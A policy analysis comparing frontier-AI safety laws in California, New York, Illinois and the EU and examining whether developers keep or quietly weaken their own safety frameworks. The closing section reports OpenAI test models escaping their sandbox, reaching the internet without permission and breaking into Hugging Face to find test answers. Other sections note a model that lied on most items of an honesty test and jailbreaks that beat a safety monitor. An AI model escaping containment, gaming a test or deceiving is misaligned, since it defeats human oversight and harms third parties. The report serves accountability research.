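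California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong industry opposition and commissioned a report from outside experts, who recommended more transparency.

The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. In the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature finds that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient. SB 53 therefore makes a voluntary practice compulsory for the largest companies. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other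 states.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's and removed the ban on deployment. CSIS reports that the initial version of the bill also required outside audits, but legislators dropped that requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it.

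Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315 and became the first state to mandate an audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the state's House unanimously, according to the Daily Herald.

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. Anthropic had published a model transparency framework for legislators to draw on. This pattern resembles what Lauren Edelman saw in civil rights law, where employers' own procedures gradually came to define compliance. But the state laws also add to Anthropic's proposal, for example by requiring developers to describe how they protect their models from theft.

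### The four regimes compared

The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the EU's AI Act. The EU column includes the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU |
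|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with a model trained on over 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Signatories of the Code whose models pose systemic risk, normally those trained on over 10²⁵ operations |
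| What it must contain | Ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten | Risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, safeguards, security and staff responsibilities |
| Minimum level of safety | None | None | None | No fixed level, but a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Who checks | No compulsory outside check | A new state office reviews incident reports | An independent auditor, every year | The EU's AI Office, and often outside evaluators |
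| Revising the framework | Yearly review; publish major changes and the reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Yearly review; send changes to the AI Office within five working days |
| Reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents | No protection of its own | Much like California | The Code bars retaliation, and EU whistleblower law applies |
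| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's was therefore the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026.

All three define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The Tumbler Ridge attack would have been far too small to count. The Code's list of systemic risks, as the AI Act defines them, includes harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

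Developers with a large enough model but revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties in the three states. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so a start-up with a powerful model and few sales could ignore the deadline for reporting an incident without facing them.

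Unlike China's Interim Measures, the state laws cover models that a developer uses only internally. A large developer in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer can choose another reasonable schedule. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the state office agrees.

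### How a company's own words become binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must describe how it approaches each of the ten topics, but it decides what the approach is. It can be penalised for four things:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- failing to report an incident
- making a false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance
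- failing to follow its own framework

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

Suppose two developers' new models both outperform human experts on a test of dangerous biology. In its framework, the first developer classifies that score as dangerous and commits not to release the model until outside evaluators have confirmed that the safeguards work. The second commits to weighing test results alongside other evidence. If both release their models without consulting outsiders, the first has broken the law and could be fined up to $1 million. The second has probably complied, as long as it weighed the evidence and described its decision truthfully.

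The law is therefore stricter on the company that made the more precise promise, which gives lawyers for both companies good reason to suggest vaguer wording next time.

New York's law offers a partial remedy. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California's requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. New York's attorney general could argue that a vague framework does not comply. The state's Department of Financial Services, which houses the new office, can also issue rules to implement the law. Those rules could probably specify how much detail a framework needs, but it is doubtful that they could set a minimum level of safety, since the law itself does not.

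A developer can also change the promises in its framework. If the first developer dropped its outside review on 1 March, it could release the model on 2 March and publish the new framework, with a justification, by 31 March. SB 53 does not specify which version applies in the meantime, though the attorney general could argue that the developer must follow the published one. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, including the steps it took to fulfil its framework, so it would be hard to hide the change for long. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, an agency would have to approve the new version, but SB 53 does not require any official to do so.

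The ban on misleading statements is broader than the duty to follow the framework. It covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, where it can do so safely. It must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

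Illinois adds an auditor, who can read the unredacted documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

The auditor mainly assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. The auditor can find that the developer missed its own threshold, but doesn't have to judge whether that threshold was sensible. EY's role was similarly limited when it audited Facebook under the DSA and adopted Meta's definitions. Even the state agency and the attorney general receive a redacted copy of the audit report, while the European Commission gets the full text of a platform's audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate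 Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few firms will qualify as auditors at first, because ordinary auditors may lack AI expertise and many AI safety specialists have never done a formal audit.

### Who may blow the whistle

Employees may notice that a company is breaking its framework long before any official does. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

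However, the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role might not be covered.

That engineer can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a legal violation. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a company could do something dangerous without violating it. If its framework permits a risky release, an employee outside the covered group may have no violation to report and little protection for reporting the danger.

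### What the European Commission can do

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can follow the Code of Practice or show that they comply in some other way. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but the European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed.

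The Code also leaves each signatory to define tiers of risk and decide which risks it will accept, with a margin for error. The signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the framework must name who oversees the risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

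The main difference from California is that the regulator can enforce a duty to mitigate systemic risk that comes from the AI Act itself, not from the developer's framework. A developer could therefore follow its framework exactly and still break the law. The AI Office could tell the second developer in the example that its safeguards were too weak, even though that developer had promised nothing more specific.

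Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can start with an informal dialogue, then demand documents. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the information the Commission wants (European Commission, *Article 91*). If the documents are not enough, the Commission can access and evaluate the model, and it can bring in independent experts to do so, according to SpringLex (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or it can restrict the model's access to the market (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*).

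Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

These powers are much stronger, but using them takes expertise. The AI Office had 140 employees in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

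### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers of general-purpose models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* describes questions about how developers prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on those evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release.

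These questions are better than asking whether a company has a policy, because the answers could reveal whether anyone acted on it. For example, a developer that had not added a safeguard recommended by an evaluator would have to admit it.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler contrasts the requests with the AI Office's very cooperative approach before August. The AI Office also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and another for companies that build on the models. But a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law, and the European Commission still describes dialogue with developers as its first choice.

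### One document for the law, another for the company

Once a safety framework has legal force, a developer has a reason to put its more ambitious promises elsewhere. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It explains how the company assesses and reduces the risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from AI sabotage and loss of control. It also covers model security and incident response.

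Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which it said would reflect what it considered best practice even where that differed from legal requirements. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework for compliance, separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

A developer's compliance framework and its voluntary policy can cover the same dangers, but they have different legal effects. If the developer breaks a promise in its compliance framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty for that alone. If the promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the attorney general would probably have to show that the company had also made a misleading statement. The developer can also change its voluntary policy without having to publish a justification within 30 days.

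Anthropic's voluntary policy includes a threshold that is met when AI research doubles in speed. Because the policy is voluntary, SB 53 clearly binds Anthropic to that threshold only if the company's compliance framework adopts it.

A court may not accept a company's separation of its voluntary safety policy from the framework it designates for compliance with SB 53. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented "technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so a voluntary policy could qualify whatever the company calls it. The attorney general could argue that the law covers both documents, while the company would reply that it had clearly designated one for compliance.

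There is a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the binding compliance framework. If every voluntary promise could lead to a penalty, a cautious company would make fewer of them, and the public would learn less about what the company considers good practice. The drawback is that readers may mistake the better-known voluntary policy for the binding one. A company could reduce this confusion by marking which voluntary commitments also appear in its compliance framework.

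### Trust, but verify what?

Support for disclosure comes from people who disagree about much else in AI policy. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo argued for it together in *Time* in 2024. Ball later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about advanced AI. Their proposals included protecting whistleblowers and publishing developers' safety cases, which are their arguments that a model is safe. They did not ask the government to decide how safe a model must be.

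*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and 12 others, including Marta Ziosi, is the fullest defence of SB 53's design. It starts from the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. The report says SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise. In return, they disclose evidence that the government can verify and use to write better rules later.

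Ball, who advised on the report, has since moved to OpenAI. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, and another, Michael Chen, now works at the California agency that receives the incident reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is and how many of them work for the companies they might otherwise help to check, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

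Critics object that this design sets no minimum standard. Under SB 53, a framework could set its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it. The law also leaves out the most important promise from Seoul, to stop if the risks become intolerable. A developer must describe how it reviews risks when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it may deploy a model despite finding a serious risk if its framework allows that.

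Hochul's complaint about specificity is a serious answer to this, because a ban on "unreasonable risk" leaves a developer to guess what a court will later consider unreasonable. A numerical limit like China's 90% pass mark would be clearer, but there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk to base one on.

Publicity may also put some pressure on companies, as it may have done on the factories in Bennear's study. Customers and journalists can compare public frameworks, and a company with an absurdly high threshold might be embarrassed into lowering it. But frameworks are harder to compare than amounts of toxic waste, especially when companies redact the evidence behind them.

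California's means of verifying developers' claims also look weak. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, but gains no new power to inspect a company or test a model. The Carnegie report itself calls the law a first step and says California should strengthen its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

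Lawmakers could add a requirement that each developer name a level of risk at which it would not deploy a model, and stop if its own assessment reached that level. Lawmakers would not have to measure catastrophic risk themselves. The requirement would be modest, because the developer would still choose the level and could choose recklessly. But its choice would be visible, and it could not adopt a framework that never requires it to stop.

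### The threat of federal preemption

Congress could replace all three state laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot normally cancel a state law by itself, so overriding the laws would require Congress or a successful lawsuit. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would override state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

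The administration became more interested in frontier risks after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. CSIS reports that the White House considered a process for proving models safe before release. The order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. That same month, the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It was evidently willing to restrict particular models while opposing general rules for their developers.

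California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois would let a federal rule replace its whole law, but only if the rule required independent audits as well as incident reports. Latham & Watkins suggests that a future federal framework with both requirements might qualify. The voluntary scheme from June requires neither.

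## Do frontier developers keep the rules they wrote?

A law that makes developers follow their own safety frameworks can only be as strict as the frameworks. Two systematic studies suggest that developers commit to fairly little in most frameworks and tend to weaken those commitments when they revise them. It is harder to tell whether developers keep their commitments, because outsiders rarely see the decisions. The best evidence comes from four public disputes and a few occasions when a company followed its rules to its own disadvantage.

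### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a supporting quotation and the reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a developer that disagrees with a score can see what to dispute.

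Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Subject | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, meaning who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

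The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because developers can borrow those practices from older industries. Yet seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside usual categories such as biological weapons and hacking. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depend on unmeasurable words like "severe". Developers mostly addressed the danger of a model escaping human control by describing research they hoped to do.

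These scores measure only the text of the frameworks, and a company may take precautions it never promised. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and several developers have since revised their frameworks. But a law like California's SB 53 enforces the text, and most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

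### Changes that a reader would miss

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions by seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who carries it out, or what the company discloses. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn of the change. There were three possible results:

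- **Announced:** the account identifies the change and its direction.
- **Partially announced:** the account mentions the general subject, but not what changed or in which direction.
- **Silent:** the account does not mention even the subject.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

*strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes*

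*lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes*

For example, Google DeepMind made 27 material changes to its framework in April 2026. In its account of the changes, it announced 14, partially announced 10 and left out 3. The strict rate, which counts partial announcements as omissions, is therefore 13 ÷ 27, or 48%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 3 ÷ 27, or 11%.

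That was the best result among the eight revisions for which Zhu calculated a rate. Across all eight, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

Some of the partial announcements did little to explain what had changed. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to every twelve. Its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Google DeepMind removed a number from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the later text refers only to "historical rates". In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

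Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to 48% if we also count the 173 commitments that developers added. Zhu classified a change as a weakening even if it strengthened the commitment in another respect. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

On the strict reading, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, so there is no real difference. Developers therefore seem to mention the subject of a change about as often whether it weakens or strengthens a rule, but are less likely to say plainly that a rule is now weaker than that it is now stronger. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything.

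The study relies heavily on AI. A version of Anthropic's Claude helped with the first round of coding, Zhu decided the doubtful cases, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. No other person coded the changes independently. The models' codings matched well on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but less well on whether the developer had announced it. A second look at the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The 64% is therefore the safer figure, although it depends on counting a vague mention as no announcement.

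### OpenAI's protection against its own model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for each of three types of capability, including hacking. If a model reaches High for hacking, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". The worry is that a model that hacks well could get around the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it.

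OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The company wrote in the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for hacking but would treat it as High, "activating the associated safeguards". It did activate safeguards against misuse by customers, but its protection against the model itself was weaker. OpenAI disclosed in the full safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for the formal report its framework describes.

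In its defence, OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026). Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's fuller account and cites two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

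The critics have the better reading, but the text is less clear than they suggest. The framework's table lists risks in one column and the required safeguards in the next. Long-range autonomy appears in the risk column, as part of the explanation of how a model could escape monitoring, but the safeguards column doesn't make it a condition. A reader could still reasonably use the explanation to interpret the requirement, and at least one outsider was unsure before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High hacking ability, but adds "probably".

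A more serious problem is that OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. The company could not rule out that the model was High on hacking, so it treated it as High. It was not as cautious about autonomy, and went without the safeguards because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous enough to need them. Its own hacking tests did suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks.

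### Google's unexplained improvement

The Midas Project also accused Google of releasing a model without publishing new safety tests. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro.

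Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first said Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further evaluations, which had shown the launch to be safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed seven days later with a separate model card (a document that describes a model and its test results). The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model.

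The case against Google is weaker than the one against OpenAI because it depends on a campaign group's inference about which model was running. The comparison also exaggerates the improvement, since a mode that reasons for longer should beat the standard model anyway. If Google did run additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, but it clearly didn't show anyone the results at the time. Its two explanations are also hard to reconcile, because if Google thought the old evaluations were enough, it would have had less reason to run new ones.

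### xAI's limit on lying

xAI had one of the few rules with a number in it. Its framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%.

According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The Midas Project replied that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a coding model, because such models often act on their own. The reply is persuasive, and the December 2025 wording of the rule, which Zhu quotes, covers "system deployment" with no exception for coding models.

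A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. We can't tell from one result whether xAI made the model more honest, stopped working on honesty once the model had passed, or was lucky. A limit of 50% is very lenient, since it lets a company release a model that lies on nearly half of the test.

In June 2026, xAI dropped the limit from its framework, which now says the company applies acceptance criteria, with a margin of security, to each risk it identifies. Zhu found no published explanation for the change. The new text may cover more kinds of risk, but outsiders can no longer compare a score with a limit.

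### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its threshold for AI research, used to include a promise to stop if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. The promise changed several times. The table paraphrases passages that Zhu quotes from four versions.

| Version | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not keep up with the required safety procedures |
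| 2.0 (October 2024) | If required safeguards were not ready, to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | To pause training a sufficiently capable model until the required security was in place |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead |

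Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to stop when a competitor is close behind, which is when stopping would hurt the company most. It also removed a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

Anthropic announced this change openly, writing in its post about the new version that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" and would set out separately what the whole industry needed to do. Zhu found no mention in Anthropic's account of the 2024 revision that the original promise to pause had become a promise to reduce the risk. On the strict reading, the 2026 account also did not identify 58 of 86 material changes. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not do so for this revision, its largest.

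Gallagher quotes two of Anthropic's defenders. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic gave in to it.

Karnofsky's argument is worth taking seriously because it fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which firms avoid findings that would cost them money. A milder consequence makes it easier for a developer to be honest. Version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports, which gave outside evaluators something to review.

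The Midas Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. It argues that if a promise to pause fails because only one company makes it, all the companies should be bound. It cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, a prediction that has held up well. The pressure Karnofsky describes could also be a reason to have someone outside the company judge the test, which would address the problem and keep the consequence.

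Anthropic changed its rule before it had to act on it, and told the public about the main change. It therefore did not break the rule here, but someone who relied on the 2023 promise would still be disappointed.

### When keeping the rule was expensive

The disputes are a biased sample because campaigners look for broken promises and people rarely report kept ones. Developers have also followed their frameworks when doing so was burdensome.

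OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking, so it added a system to monitor users, sent some risky requests to a less capable model and made frequent users of advanced hacking features verify their identity. These measures inconvenienced paying customers. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, only 37% of the user prompts that the monitor flagged were high-risk. OpenAI also published results that reflected badly on its safeguards. Testers found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they tried and 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have.

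On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a later model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level, and said the company had delayed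 parts of the model's development and release.

This is real safety work, because the company changed its decisions to its own disadvantage. It is less clear how much of this the framework caused. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI also cited that incident as a reason for the slowdown. Any company might have stopped to repair its defences after that, even without a framework.

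OpenAI's compliance with its rule is also debatable. It continued some work on Astra throughout August and restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It could reply that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then. But the 2025 framework had left the Critical standard to be written later, so within a few weeks OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged that it had met it. Some critics thought it should have acted sooner. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that a model involved in the July incident already seemed to meet the Critical criteria.

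On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, another disclosure that a company might have preferred to avoid. The statement reversed Anthropic's August position, and the company could have waited, since its conclusion relied on what it expected of future models.

However, several circumstances made the statement easier for Anthropic to make. It was in a stock-market filing, where investors may welcome news of rapid progress and the law punishes companies that leave out important facts. METR had already found it plausible that the company was over the line. Crossing the line also had milder consequences for Anthropic after version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause. This fits Karnofsky's argument that a company will admit more when an admission has milder consequences, but one case with so many other explanations cannot confirm it.

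### Which failures can the law reach?

In the disputes, companies failed to keep their own rules by reading them narrowly, ignoring them or rewriting them. A single company can do more than one of these, as xAI did when it exceeded its limit on lying and later removed the limit.

| Failure | Example | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | OpenAI's missing misalignment safeguards; perhaps Google's Deep Think | A penalty is possible if the company's reading is wrong | The Commission can require stronger safeguards whichever reading is right |
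| Ignoring the rule | xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 | The clearest case for a penalty, but only since January 2026 | The Commission can act if the company failed to reduce a systemic risk |
| Rewriting the rule | Anthropic's promise to pause; xAI's limit on lying | The company must publish the new version and a justification | The company must send the AI Office the new version with a changelog, and must still reduce the risks |

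SB 53 works best against a company that ignores a definite rule. xAI released a coding model with a score of 71.9% in August 2025, before the law took effect. If it had done so in February 2026, while its framework still included a limit on that score, California's attorney general would have had a fairly simple case.

A developer that reads its own rule narrowly is harder to punish because the state first has to show what the rule means. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would be a reasonable test case because in February 2026 the Preparedness Framework was the obvious document for the state to enforce under SB 53. OpenAI's separate compliance framework dates from May 2026, so in a similar dispute today, the company could argue that the law binds it only to the newer document.

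Google's case might depend on a different duty, which is to publish a report at launch. If the updated Deep Think did run on a new model, that duty may have applied whatever Google's framework says about evaluations, and the company would have published its report a week late.

Consumer-protection laws may cover promises that SB 53 does not. They generally forbid companies to mislead customers, so they could apply to statements about a voluntary policy. In August 2026, state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection law, among other state and federal laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

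SB 53 handles the rewriting of rules worse than any other failure, as Anthropic's compliance framework illustrates. The framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, shows that Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research in June 2026 and again in July, the second time to match its voluntary policy. A version of the threshold is therefore in the document that SB 53 makes binding. But a company can hardly violate a threshold if it has not promised to do anything on reaching it, and Gallagher objects that the framework's risk levels, as they stood earlier in the year, came with no binding safeguards.

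Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to their frameworks and say whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment. A justification explains why a company changed its framework, but a company can write a good one without mentioning half of the changes. Zhu found no sign that silent changes became rarer after SB 53 took effect, though with so few revisions this is weak evidence. A list would help regulators and journalists find the changes, though it would not stop a developer from weakening its rules.

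xAI may have breached even the existing duty. Its June 2026 revision made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. SB 53 probably covers xAI, and if so, the company had 30 days to publish a justification. Zhu, writing in September, had found none. The attorney general could seek a penalty for the missing justification, but could not make xAI restore its limit on lying.

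## Did the duties work when AI systems caused real incidents?

Frontier AI laws also require developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents. That duty led to little reporting when several incidents occurred in the summer of 2026. California concluded that its law required no report on the best-known case. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of that case but filed no formal report on another. Most of what the public knows about the incidents came from the companies, a victim and journalists.

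### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and kept them in an environment without direct internet access. The models got out of this environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, to look for the test's answers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

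| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent (a model working on its own) using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose AI was responsible, and says it has told law enforcement |
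| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
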